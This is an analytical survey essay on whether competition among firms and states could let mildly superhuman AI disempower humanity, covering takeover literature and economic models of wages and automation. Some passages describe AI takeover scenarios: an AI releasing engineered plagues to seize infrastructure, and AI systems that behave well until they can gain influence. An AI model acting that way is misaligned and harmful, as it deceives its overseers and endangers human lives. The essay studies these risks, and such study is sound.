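# Whether mildly superhuman AI could be an existential risk through economic and military competition

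## The question and the argument

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI leads to human extinction, or to a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces this worry from the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 of machines coming to dominate people, through the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made it a subject of systematic study in the 2000s. In the most familiar version, an AI far more intelligent than any human pursues a goal that its makers did not intend, and nobody can stop it.

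In a second version of the argument, AI is much less capable. It becomes somewhat better than capable people at most work, costs less to run than they cost to employ, and improves little after that. Firms replace their staff because competitors are doing so. Governments and armies follow, because a country that insists on human workers, officials and officers grows poorer and weaker than its rivals. Eventually people own little, decide little, and depend on the goodwill of institutions that have no use for them. All this happens without an AI rebelling or anyone staging a coup. A person could consistently accept this argument and reject the claim that a vastly superior AI would be dangerous, or the reverse.

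### Terms

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. This is close to the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which Kasirzadeh adopts. Bostrom's is wider and covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so an Earth run by flourishing AIs without people could be a clear catastrophe under Ord's definition but not under Bostrom's. Ord also takes a catastrophe to be a single decisive event, rather than many bad events that add up. A slow loss of control may contain no such event, but the argument about competition depends only on how much people end up losing and whether they can ever get it back.

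An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which each AI builds a better one, until AI far surpasses humans. The phrase comes from the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that such a process would leave human intelligence "far behind". A related term, "hard takeoff", means that AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is enough superiority over everyone else to take control of the world. Bostrom's definition, quoted in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (Sotala 2016), requires advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An AI, a company or a country could hold such an advantage.

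*Mildly superhuman AI* is AI that is somewhat, but not vastly, better than capable humans at most work, and cheaper to run. Although its advantage in ability is modest, the range of work is broad, including management, research, administration and command. If "most work" also includes building, nursing and fighting, the definition covers robots as well as software.

*Competitive pressure alone* means rivalry between firms or states, with no AI seeking power and no group of people staging a coup. Many accounts of how AI could go wrong combine rivalry with AI that has its own aims, which makes it easy to blame the rivalry for an outcome that the AI's aims caused.

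### Why a small edge could matter

Small differences in ability seldom decide much among people. If a firm hires an engineer 10% better than any at its rivals, it has only one such engineer, who sleeps, takes holidays and may leave. A trained AI model is a file, so whoever holds it can run one copy or 100,000, paying only for the computing power, and every copy starts with all that the original learned in training. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) lists cheap copying and work without fatigue among the advantages of AI over human labour. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. A copy of a model can work nearly all of them, so with equal output per hour it would produce around four times as much.

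Price may matter more than either. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models direct research on AI itself. Its eight open-ended tasks included choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. In each task, a human expert or the model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same AI coding agent did the programming. The 24 experts, at least two per task, had the same limits as the models, including 40 hours of computing on a single high-end processor. The models were compared with the best expert's attempt at each task, which is a fairly demanding standard.

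Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that yardstick in using computing time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which is roughly the advantage that "mildly superhuman" suggests. The gap in cost was much larger. An average run cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert, including salary at $119 an hour, so a laboratory could pay for about 32 of the model's runs for the price of one expert's.

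The tasks favored the models in one respect, because each provided a fast, clean score, which real research rarely does. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the tasks, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the human baseline to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, and the comparison is hard on the model because the humans had been able to see the score. Experts were also better at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied from run to run and ignored any gain smaller than that, whereas one of the leading models rarely repeated an experiment. Still, a model about half as good as hoped would probably be worth using if it costs a thirtieth as much as a human researcher.

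This suggests that a weaker assumption could be enough for the argument. If AI is cheap enough, it need not be better than people to replace them. A small edge in quality matters most in winner-take-all contests, such as a bid for a contract or an exchange of missiles.

### How the argument took shape

*Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (Krakovna, 2015) responds to the common view that AI is not much to worry about because an intelligence explosion sounds like science fiction. Krakovna thought an explosion fairly likely, but expected general AI (AI able to do most tasks that people can) to be an existential risk even if explosions were impossible. Five of Krakovna's six reasons concern the AI itself. An AI with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and preserve itself. Instructions have unintended results. Human values are hard to write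 down in code, and an AI that understood them perfectly might still not adopt them. Software with internet access is hard to contain. The remaining reason is that researchers, companies and governments all gain by building the most powerful AI they can, as quickly as they can.

Krakovna added that slow progress might not keep humans in control, because academia and governments respond slowly even to changes that take years, and humans are "not famous for their ability to solve coordination problems". In 2015, rivalry was already part of the argument as a reason people would build dangerous AI, but the danger still came mostly from what the AI does in pursuit of its goals.

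Sotala asked what an AI would have to be good at, and how good, in order to take over. If attack is easier than defence, a small lead in one crucial skill might be enough. In the essay's example, an AI is better at biological warfare than humans are at defending against it, and moderately good at logistics and production. It releases plagues, then uses legally purchased drone factories to build its own infrastructure and take over the facilities that people have abandoned. An AI that depended on power stations run by humans could not follow this plan without killing people it needs. An AI designed to care about people now alive would have to find a gentler method, which would probably take more skill. The essay contributed the idea that an AI need only beat humanity's defences at their weakest point, so the general gap in intelligence may hardly matter. In a comment closer to the competitive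 argument than the essay itself, a reader replied that a slow takeoff could also consist of AIs gradually becoming better than humans at more and more jobs, and coming to dominate the economy that way.

By 2017 the debate had also produced the point that an AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage before an intelligence explosion. An AI can set off an explosion once it is sufficiently better than human researchers at building AI, and it gains a decisive advantage once it is sufficiently better than humanity at getting its way in the world. Nobody knows which threshold is lower, and people have often been surprised by which abilities come easily to AI. An AI might also decline to build a better one because it could not be sure the successor would share its preferences. An advantage gained without an explosion would be smaller, so attempts to contain the AI would be more likely to succeed.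 It would also come more slowly, which would leave time for several AIs to gain the upper hand over humanity but not over one another.

Both of these arguments are about an AI that takes control. Displacement, the replacement of people by AI in paid work, administration, command or fighting, is a separate issue, and evidence about takeover has little bearing on it. For example, perfect defences against engineered plagues would prevent the scenario in Sotala's essay, but AI could still replace workers. A law that reserved jobs for people would likewise do nothing about an AI that had copied itself out of a laboratory.

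*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) shifted the concern from a single AI to society as a whole. In the first of the essay's two parts, AI makes institutions very good at improving whatever they can measure quickly, but much less good at what people actually care about. Police forces learn to lower the number of complaints by suppressing them, and companies learn to raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators. People do get richer for a while, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Some states may try to slow down, but they "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". Christiano gives this claim about states only half a sentence, but later writers defend it at length.

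In the second part, training produces some AI systems that seek influence. These systems behave well as long as doing so earns them more influence. Then, in a war or a serious cyberattack, many automated systems fail together and people cannot recover control. Christiano presents both parts as what happens if researchers fail to solve "intent alignment", the problem of getting AI to try to do what its users want. The story therefore depends on this failure as well as on competition. One commenter complained that the story's mild phrasing misleads readers into picturing a world without robot armies. The commenter argued that once every effective army is robotic, an AI in conflict with humanity would have a military force that even a united humanity could not overcome.

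*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) continues the story until humans go extinct. Software companies sell an assistant that automates management. Firms that do not use it fall behind, so nearly all adopt it. The most automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, and within a few years they have replaced almost all their human workers, with generous severance pay. This network, which Critch calls the "production web", sells people abundant goods at very low prices, which makes it hard to bring a legal case against it. Countries with loose rules attract these firms and boom, while countries with strict rules either loosen them or lose significance. By the time people are certain that the firms are working against their survival, the firms' facilities are well defended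 and people depend on them for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen dwindle until humans can no longer survive.

The same essay tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed by the firms. The term in the essay's title refers to a process that continues whichever people, firms or machines carry out each step. If that is right, fixing or shutting down one company's AI would accomplish little. But the story depends heavily on the assumption that the firms' "true objectives" are opaque products of training that nobody chose. If each firm's AI faithfully served its shareholders, it would be much harder to explain why the firms would use up the oxygen.

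Missing from all of this was an account of why economies and states serve people in the first place, and Kulveit and colleagues supplied one. They argue in six steps:

- Large social systems such as the economy, the state and culture serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
- People keep these systems in line openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems run on human labour and thought.
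- As AI takes over the labour and the thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
- Where a system already rewards something that is bad for people, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
- Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing staff can spend the profits on influencing laws and public opinion, and so clear the way for more replacement.
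- The result could be a loss of human influence that is effectively irreversible, which would be an existential catastrophe.

None of this requires sudden progress or a coordinated attempt by AIs to gain power, so it is the closest argument in the literature to one from competitive pressure alone. Kulveit and colleagues published a version at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. By October 2026 the idea had appeared in general news. In *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026), CBS News reported that one researcher described it as "a civilization-scale problem".

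Kasirzadeh separates *decisive* AI existential risk, an abrupt large-scale event that kills or permanently cripples humanity, from *accumulative* risk, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. The competitive argument belongs with the accumulative kind because it has no single fatal event. The fit is slightly imperfect, because Kasirzadeh describes institutions and markets breaking down, while in the competitive argument they may work better than ever but stop serving people.

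Grace (2026) argues in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* that mass unemployment caused by AI would very likely be the visible part of a general loss of human power. People get their way by earning wages, investing, forming alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics, and an AI good enough to make them unemployable would very likely be better at the rest too. If people lost only the ability to earn wages, Grace thinks, the upheaval would be excruciating but would probably not herald extinction. This argument also depends on AI agents having the wrong goals, and Grace accepts that unemployment could come without extinction if people built AI that cared about them in the right way.

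### The premises

Put together, and without the parts about AI that has its own agenda, the argument looks like this:

1. AI comes to do most work slightly better than capable people, and more cheaply.
2. Firms that keep people in that work lose to firms that do not.
3. States that discriminate against AI lose economic and military strength.
4. So no state can hold out for long.
5. Institutions serve people largely because they need them.
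6. So displacement ends in permanent disempowerment or death.

None of the writers above states all six in this form, though Kulveit and colleagues come close. Each premise takes something for granted.

The claim about work doesn't cover every task, and the tasks it leaves out could matter a great deal. If AI did nine tenths of all tasks but could not proceed without the last tenth, the people who did that tenth would have strong bargaining power.

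If wages make up 60% of a firm's costs and a rival gets the same work from AI for a tenth of that wage bill, the rival's total costs are 54% lower. Very few firms could survive that for long. But this assumes real competition. A monopoly, a public hospital, or a restaurant whose customers like human waiters may keep its staff for years.

For states, the argument is that a country which restricts AI produces less, so it can afford fewer weapons, and its human commanders react more slowly than the enemy's machines. The conclusion that "no state can hold out" follows only if states can't agree to hold back together and falling behind is fatal. Falling behind often isn't fatal, since a country can be poorer than its neighbours for a very long time and remain independent. The strict countries in Critch's story "fall behind in significance", which is not the same as being conquered.

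The claim about institutions depends mostly on how strongly "largely" is meant. Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If that need is the main reason governments treat citizens tolerably, displacement removes the reason, but it removes only part of it if elections, courts and habit have force of their own.

The last step of the argument is the hardest to get right. Christiano, Critch and Grace all reach their worst outcomes partly by assuming AI with objectives that nobody intended. If AI instead does what its owners want, the argument needs another reason why everyone, including the owners, ends up powerless. Otherwise, the conclusion is only that most people lose out to a few. That would also be terrible, but it might call for different remedies.

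### What it means to discriminate against AI

In the third premise, discrimination against AI means rules or customs that favour humans over equally or more capable AI. The word does not imply that anyone has wronged the AI. Discrimination here covers three different policies. A country can keep AI out of jobs, for instance by requiring a human teacher in every classroom. It can keep AI out of decisions, by requiring that a human judge pass sentence or that a human officer approve each strike. Or it can keep AI out of ownership, by barring it from holding property or controlling a company on its own account.

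A country could discriminate against AI in jobs, decisions or ownership, and these policies are unlikely to set it back equally. Keeping AI out of jobs gives up whatever it would have produced beyond what people produce. Keeping it out of decisions mainly makes them slower, which may be trivial in a planning office and fatal in air defence. Keeping it out of ownership might reduce output very little, because an AI can do the same work in the same factory whether or not the profits go to a person. Restricting ownership also protects people's claim on what the economy produces, which may matter most once wages have gone. So a country might discriminate heavily in ownership and hardly at all in jobs, and lose little ground to its rivals. If such a policy were also enough to keep people secure, the disadvantages of discrimination would not show that every state must eventually abandon it.

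Kulveit and colleagues discuss limits on AI in all three areas as possible remedies, but they acknowledge that countries that adopt such limits may fall behind those that do not. The ownership rule has a second problem, because a person can legally own a company while understanding nothing of what its AI managers do. In Critch's story, humans still sit on the companies' boards but cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it.

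### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The word "disempowerment" in the conclusion also has two meanings, which Kulveit and colleagues distinguish. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off but lose most of their share of influence over the economy and the state. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can no longer secure even their basic needs. Critch's production web moves from the first to the second, with years of cheap goods and free-spending firms before people run out of drinking water.

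Absolute disempowerment of everyone, if permanent, is an existential catastrophe on any definition that considers only what happens to humanity, though perhaps not on Bostrom's if AIs went on to flourish. Relative disempowerment is harder to classify. Humanity might be healthy, rich and safe for a million years, but have about as much say over events as a well-kept pet. Some people would regard that as a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. Others would call it a disappointment, or even a success by historical standards. The answer probably depends on what those in control do with everything else, and on whether the comfort lasts once nobody can enforce it. The second question connects relative to absolute disempowerment, because people who have lost influence but kept their comforts hold them at the discretion of others, and would have no means of objecting if those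 comforts were taken away.

Evidence of relative disempowerment is therefore not necessarily evidence of absolute disempowerment. If labour's share of income were falling towards zero, that would be evidence of relative disempowerment, but it would not settle whether absolute disempowerment would follow. The argument for absolute disempowerment also needs a reason why whoever controls the land, energy and factories would stop supplying people, even though supplying them would take a shrinking fraction of a growing economy.

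### How well the assumptions fit AI in late 2026

The AI of December 2026 doesn't fit either "mildly superhuman" or "no explosion" well. In mathematics the best models are far more than mildly superhuman, and Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, remark on how fast they are solving extremely complex open problems. On much paid work they remain behind people, and on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, the best agents still fail more often than they succeed. Abilities are uneven even within one profession. Hall and Myers found that the newest models design studies better than the published work of a leading political scientist but mostly fail to pick better questions. "Mildly superhuman" is therefore at best an average of very unequal abilities, and displacement would begin in some occupations long before the average reached that level.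 The "no explosion" assumption is uncertain because AI is now part of the process that improves AI. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the efficiency with which the leading models use experimental computing time has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of the models' final results, ignoring how much computing they used, has kept doubling only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. None of the 540 final submissions that the study classified contained a component that was new to the literature, and the study did not test whether models can choose problems worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their efficiency trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability it gives to a runaway driven by research judgment alone rose from 51% to 88%, though they call this a naive extrapolation and not a forecast. It seems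 fair to say that no explosion has happened yet, but it is unsafe to assume that none will. The competitive argument holds despite that uncertainty up to a point, since it only requires that firms and states have enough time to replace most workers with AI before AI far surpasses everyone.

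## Economic models of wages, ownership and automation

Economists usually answer the fear that machines will leave people without work by pointing out that people can find paid work even when a machine is better than they are at everything. This is correct but much less reassuring than it seems, and economic models of AI labour disagree mostly about how much less.

### Comparative advantage

A producer has a *comparative advantage* in a good if it gives up less of other things to make that good than another producer would. Suppose that an hour of AI time yields either 10 contracts or 20 sets of accounts, and an hour of a person's time yields either 1 contract or 10 sets of accounts. The AI is better at both, but it gives up half a contract for each set of accounts, while the person gives up only a tenth of one. If the AI moves one hour from accounts to contracts, it produces 10 more contracts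 and 20 fewer sets of accounts. Two people can replace those accounts by each moving an hour from contracts to accounts, which gives up 2 contracts, so the economy gains 8 contracts. As long as AI time is limited, somebody has a reason to hire the people.

The same example shows how little they might earn. An hour of a person's accounting saves half an hour of AI time. If AI time costs 20 dollars an hour, a firm will pay at most 10 dollars for the person's hour, because above that price it would buy more AI time instead. In general, the wage for an hour of work cannot stay above the cost of the computing that does the same work. If that cost falls to 1 dollar, the wage cannot stay above 1 dollar. The person still has a comparative advantage in accounting and can still find a job, but comparative advantage does not guarantee that the wage will cover the price of food.

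Matthew Barnett argues in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that a job can always exist at a low enough wage, so the useful question is whether people can find work that pays enough to live on. Comparative advantage guarantees that both sides gain from trade, but the gains can be tiny.

According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* (2026), the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, averaged over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. If that rate applied to paid work, a task that needed $10 of computing would need about 77 cents' worth a year later. The rate probably doesn't apply so neatly, because a test score is much easier to get than finished work that somebody has checked. The ceiling also applies only to work that AI can do well enough for the customer.

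### If computing is the only scarce thing

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) presents the most reassuring of the formal models, which is also the one in which people matter least. It describes the long run of an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning the know-how to do any useful work with enough computing power. Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, assumes that the supply of computing power grows without limit, and that the amount needed to reproduce each human skill falls for a while and then settles at a fixed level.

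Restrepo distinguishes *bottleneck* work, such as producing energy or food, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, such as crafts, hospitality or perhaps judging court cases, which does not. AI ends up doing at least part of every bottleneck job, even though comparative advantage might suggest that people should keep some of these jobs to themselves. The number of people is roughly fixed, so a bottleneck job that only people did could not expand with the rest of the economy and would eventually limit its growth. Once AI does part of a bottleneck job, the cost of computing sets the price of that work.

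If one more unit of computing adds A dollars of output, and reproducing an hour of someone's work takes C units, that person's hourly wage is then A times C dollars. People in supplementary jobs that firms leave to humans earn less than that. If they earned more, firms would automate those jobs too.

In this economy wages stop growing but do not collapse, and average wages end up higher than before AGI. Restrepo says the claim about averages holds "if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). People who need only their own skills could always ignore the machines, trade among themselves and produce what they used to, so if they deal with the machines' owners instead, they must on average be getting at least as much. Once they also need land or energy, that option may disappear, because the machines' owners can outbid them for these resources. Average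 wages can also rise while many people lose, and people whose skills turn out to take little computing to replicate would earn very little.

The labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work, still goes to zero, because output grows with computing and wages do not. By Restrepo's own figures, that limit is a long way off. Restrepo estimates that all the world's computers perform about 10^21 operations a second. Eight billion human brains would perform 8 × 10^24, thousands of times more, even at 10^15 each, the low end of the estimates Restrepo uses. However, AI may not need a brain's worth of computing to do a job. Going by Epoch AI's count, the chips due to ship through 2027 will have enough memory to run between 33 and 171 million copies of a frontier model at once. If each copy worked around the clock and matched a person hour for hour, they would equal roughly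 145 to 750 million full-time workers, compared with the more than three billion in the world. Efficient open models could run in the billions, so computing may not stay scarce for long.

Hanson (2001), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, reaches a much bleaker result for wages from fairly similar assumptions. In Hanson's simplest model, output depends on labour, ordinary computers and all other capital. Labour is the sum of human and machine labour, and the price of computers halves every two years. At first machine labour costs too much to be worth buying. Computers do only what they are best at, which makes human work more valuable, so wages rise with output per person. Once machine labour becomes worth buying, an hour of human work is worth only what the equivalent machine earns. Investors keep adding machines until the return on the last one matches its falling price, so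 wages fall about as fast as computer prices. At that rate, a wage of $40 an hour would fall to $1.25 in ten years.

Meanwhile, with parameter values that Hanson calls conservative, economic growth rises from 4.3% a year to 45%, and world output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. The model doesn't involve an intelligence explosion, since each machine only has to match a worker.

The two models differ over whether each added computer is worth less than the one before. Restrepo assumes that doubling the inputs doubles output and that only computing and skill are scarce, so the billionth processor earns as much as the first. Hanson assumes that doubling every input less than doubles output and that computers keep getting cheaper to make. If AI becomes only mildly superhuman and then improves little, the cost of running it might also level off, which would fit Restrepo's model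 better. But chips and power plants could keep getting cheaper long after AI stopped getting smarter.

### Work that only people can do

Wages can also hold up if some work stays human. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs for each. Machines can do the tasks below a certain point in the ranking as well as people can, while only people can do the tasks above it, and that point moves up over time. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one is of little use without more of the others.

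In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can fall well before machines can do every task. Wages stay high as long as the tasks that machines can't do require all the available workers. Once those tasks need fewer people, the rest must work at tasks that machines also do, and competition pulls everyone's wage down to the cost of using a machine instead. With the capital stock that Korinek and Suh start from, this happens when machines can do about 82% of tasks. Building more machines and factories raises the threshold, because the extra output of automated tasks creates more demand for the human ones. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation.

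Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of the race:

- Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. Output grows about 2% a year and wages roughly keep up, as they have over the past century.
- Machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, while growth settles at 18% a year.
- Machines can do everything within 5 years. Wages collapse after about 3 years.
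- Machines quickly take over a large block of tasks, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

"Collapse" here means a 64% fall in the wage, from about 1.40 units, calculated from the starting values, to 0.50. Someone earning 60,000 dollars a year would end up on about 21,000 and stay there while the economy doubled roughly every four years. That would be a disaster for many households, but it is not starvation, and nothing in this version of the model would push wages any lower.

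The fourth simulation fits the uneven abilities of current AI better than the others, and it shows that a fall in wages may not be permanent. A temporary collapse could still do lasting damage if people lost their savings or political influence in the meantime.

Work can also stay human because people want it to. Korinek and Suh call jobs such as priest, judge and lawmaker "nostalgic" if society reserves them for humans after machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing even when full automation is technically possible. In a similar example from Hanson, wealthy people insist on being served by real humans, so labour keeps 5% of output instead of nothing. Wages then rise with the economy again, but output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

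This nine-month difference in doubling time bears on the premise that discrimination against AI weakens a country, because the difference compounds. After ten years, a country whose output doubled every 18 months would have grown about 100-fold, and one whose output doubled every 27 months about 22-fold. Korinek and Suh likewise find that slowing automation can raise wages substantially, but that the economy gives up a growing fraction of output. If customers freely prefer human waiters, they lose nothing that matters to them, though their country may still end up with fewer drones than its neighbour.

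Human and machine work may also be close but imperfect substitutes, a middle case between tasks that only people can do and tasks for which people and machines are interchangeable. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell points out that machines may then be able to run the whole economy without people and still make each person's work more valuable. For example, a school full of excellent machines might not need a human teacher, but the machines might make a teacher's work far more valuable. Wages could then be high even if labour's share of income was tiny, so a falling labour share does not by itself show that workers are getting poorer.

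### Scarce land and energy

Barnett's argument in the Epoch AI essay starts from the fixed supply of land. In a simple model, output depends on labour, capital and land, and doubling all three doubles output. If AI doubles the effective number of workers and investors double the capital, but land stays the same, output less than doubles and each worker adds less than before. The same effect kept most people close to subsistence before the Industrial Revolution, when populations grew on limited farmland.

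In an economy of humans, when wages fall below what a person needs to live, people starve, labour becomes scarcer and wages recover. If AI can do all human work, the floor on wages becomes the cost of running an AI, which may be far below the cost of keeping a person alive. Wages could then keep falling past the level a person needs to survive. In the essay's illustration, so many machines compete for land that food becomes too expensive for an ordinary worker to buy.

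How fast this would happen depends on how important land is to production. If land accounts for a tenth of output in the standard formula Barnett uses, multiplying both labour and capital by 1,000 only halves wages, and doubling productivity would offset that. Labour and capital would both have to grow ten-billion-fold to cut wages to a tenth. Wages would fall sooner if land or energy were hard to replace with other inputs, because their share of output would then rise as they became scarce.

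Barnett accepts that better technology could keep wages rising for many years, but argues that it can't do so forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Barnett adds that wages could fall sooner if AI workers multiply faster than the railways, factories and power lines they need. He estimates a roughly 1 in 3 chance that wages will be below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These are personal guesses, and the formal argument supports the 100-year estimate much better than the 20-year one.

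Korinek and Suh find that even a small fixed input can overturn their most optimistic scenario. When minerals or other irreplaceable matter have a 10% share of output, and automation proceeds at the usual 1% of remaining tasks a year, wages peak after about 10 years. By year 25 labour is no longer scarce, although an unlimited number of tasks still require humans. The shortage of matter limits how much capital anyone wants to build, so automation outpaces capital accumulation. In another extension, AI automates research, and wages and output both rise explosively. Korinek and Suh do not combine the two effects, but they expect that fixed resources would eventually hold back both production and research.

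Of these assumptions, the scarcity of land and energy most supports the competitive argument. If only computing is scarce, people can be fairly comfortable even when they are irrelevant to the economy. But if they have to bid against machines for the same land and electricity, other people's growth can make them poorer in absolute terms, even if nobody wishes them harm.

### The layoff trap

All of these models treat automation as efficient, meaning that firms replace people when doing so raises total output. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that competition could push firms to automate more than is good even for their owners, because laid-off workers are also customers.

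The model has N identical firms selling in one market. Each chooses a fraction a of its tasks to automate. Replacing a worker saves s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. It also removes l from total spending on the firms' products, because the worker recovers only part of the lost income and would have spent some of the rest in this market. Finally, each further task is harder to automate than the one before, at a total cost of (k/2)a² per task position. Compared with a world in which nobody automates, a firm's profit per position changes by:

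s × (own a) − l × (average a across firms) − (k/2) × (own a)²

A firm that automates a little more gains s and pays k × a in extra friction. It also lowers everybody's sales, but all the firms share that loss, so its own part is only l/N. It stops when s − l/N − k × a = 0, which gives:

a = (s − l/N)/k

If the firms chose together, they would count the whole loss of spending and stop at:

a = (s − l)/k

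Suppose that the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.3, so s = 0.7. Laid-off workers recover 30% of their income and would have spent half of the remaining 70% in this market, so l = 0.35. With k = 1 and N = 10, each firm automates 0.7 − 0.035 = 0.665 of its tasks. The best rate for the firms as a group is 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35, so competition nearly doubles automation.

Owners and workers both do worse in the race than at the joint optimum. Compared with no automation, owners gain about 0.061 per position at the joint optimum but only about 0.012 in the race. Workers' total income falls to about 76% of its original level at the joint optimum and to 53% in the race. With an unlimited number of firms, each would automate 70% of its tasks and owners would gain nothing. A monopolist would stop at 35% because it would bear the entire loss of spending.

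Foresight doesn't help, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do. A firm that fully understands the problem still chooses a level of automation of 0.665. In the extreme case where automation involves no friction and each layoff destroys more spending than it saves in costs, every firm replaces all its workers and all the firms end up poorer than when they started. This is a clear example of competitive pressure alone producing a result that nobody involved would choose.

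The trap gets worse if AI also raises output per task. Each firm then automates more in the hope of taking customers from its rivals, but because all of them do it, no firm gains market share. Prices fall, however, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not claim that more productive AI makes people worse off overall.

A tax on profits does not change the automation rate, because the rate that maximises a firm's profit also maximises the 70% left after a 30% tax. A universal basic income does not change it either, because it raises a firm's sales by the same amount however much the firm automates. A tax of l × (1 − 1/N) on each automated task, or 0.315 in the example, brings every firm's automation rate back to 0.35. But according to the paper, a country that imposed such a tax alone could drive automation abroad, which brings back the problem of rivalry between states.

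The trap depends on spending leaving the market, which might not happen for at least two reasons. First, owners could spend their profits in the same market. If they spent half, each firm in the example would automate 0.636 of its tasks instead of 0.665, so this helps only a little unless owners spend nearly all their profits there. Second, investment in AI could give displaced workers new jobs building data centres and power stations. If those jobs paid as much as the old ones, l would be zero and the gap would vanish. If they paid more, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt this will happen, because displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses of income.

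They also believe that a model with many markets would show a bigger problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others. That is plausible in a recession but less convincing over decades, because when owners don't spend their profits on consumer goods, they generally buy something else, such as machines, and that spending becomes income for the sellers.

The trap gives only limited support to an argument about existential risk, because it hurts owners only while their firms need human customers, and such firms have a reason to care whether people have money. In Critch's story of the production web, the automated firms mostly trade with one another. Owners might then escape the trap, but workers would no longer matter as customers or employees.

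### Gradual and sudden displacement

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) examines when AI replaces workers gradually and when it replaces them all at once. Gradual replacement would make it easier to see people's position deteriorating. According to the paper, the pace depends on how well people and AI work in the same firm.

One model separates *competence* (skill at tasks) from *coordination* (how well a group works as it grows). Its example has 14 workers: six coders who write badly, six writers who code badly, and two coordinators who are poor at both but help others work together. A firm's competence is only about as high as its weaker skill, so a coder alone scores 1.8, while a balanced team of coders and writers scores 5. A team of people can therefore beat an AI that is better than most of the team's members individually.

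When AI that matches the average person arrives, all 14 workers keep their jobs, so employment figures alone would not show that their wages fall. Wages drop from 4.15 to 2.90 for the coders and writers and from 2.41 to 1.30 for the coordinators, because firms can copy the AI as often as they like and the extra output lowers prices.

AI displaces workers gradually when mixed teams do better than teams of only people or only AI, because firms then employ both and shift toward AI as it improves. In one simulation, where the lowest wage people will accept is set higher, a mixed firm steadily reduces its coders and writers from 4.58 (the model allows fractions) to none as the AI's skill score rises from 3 to about 3.3.

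Displacement is sudden when humans and AI work badly together in the same firm. For instance, people may slow down a group of AI agents that share their work instantly, while the AI adds little to a human team. All-human and all-AI firms then compete on cost. In the second simulation, the AI's task skills stay the same and only its coordination improves. All 12 coders and writers have jobs until AI firms become cheaper than human ones. Every human firm then closes, and all 12 lose their jobs. The same economy can go through both phases, first a slow decline inside mixed firms and then a sudden collapse as AI gets better at working with AI.

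In the sudden case, falling wages give some warning. Where AI firms are already active, human wages in the model fall towards the lowest level people will accept while everyone remains employed. Jobs disappear only once wages reach that level, so a government that tracked only unemployment would notice the problem quite late.

Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts. They think poor coordination helps explain why capable AI has so far changed the economy so little. In the studies they cite, teams of AI agents fail on 41% to 87% of tasks in benchmark workflows, and adding agents makes sequential planning worse. If they are right, better coordination among AI agents may matter more for jobs than further gains in each agent's abilities. A firm made entirely of mildly superhuman AI could also outcompete human firms because of how it is organised, even if no member is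 vastly more intelligent than a person.

### Who owns the machines

If wages fell to zero, only people with no other income would be unable to survive. If AI can't own property, all the income that workers lose goes to people who own chips, land, patents and shares. Hanson noted in 2001 that consumption per person could rise rapidly while wages fell, provided humans kept a fixed fraction of capital. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further and expect full automation to make most people vastly better off even as their wages collapse. The essay was published by Mechanize, a company with a stake in automation, but the arithmetic behind the claim is sound.

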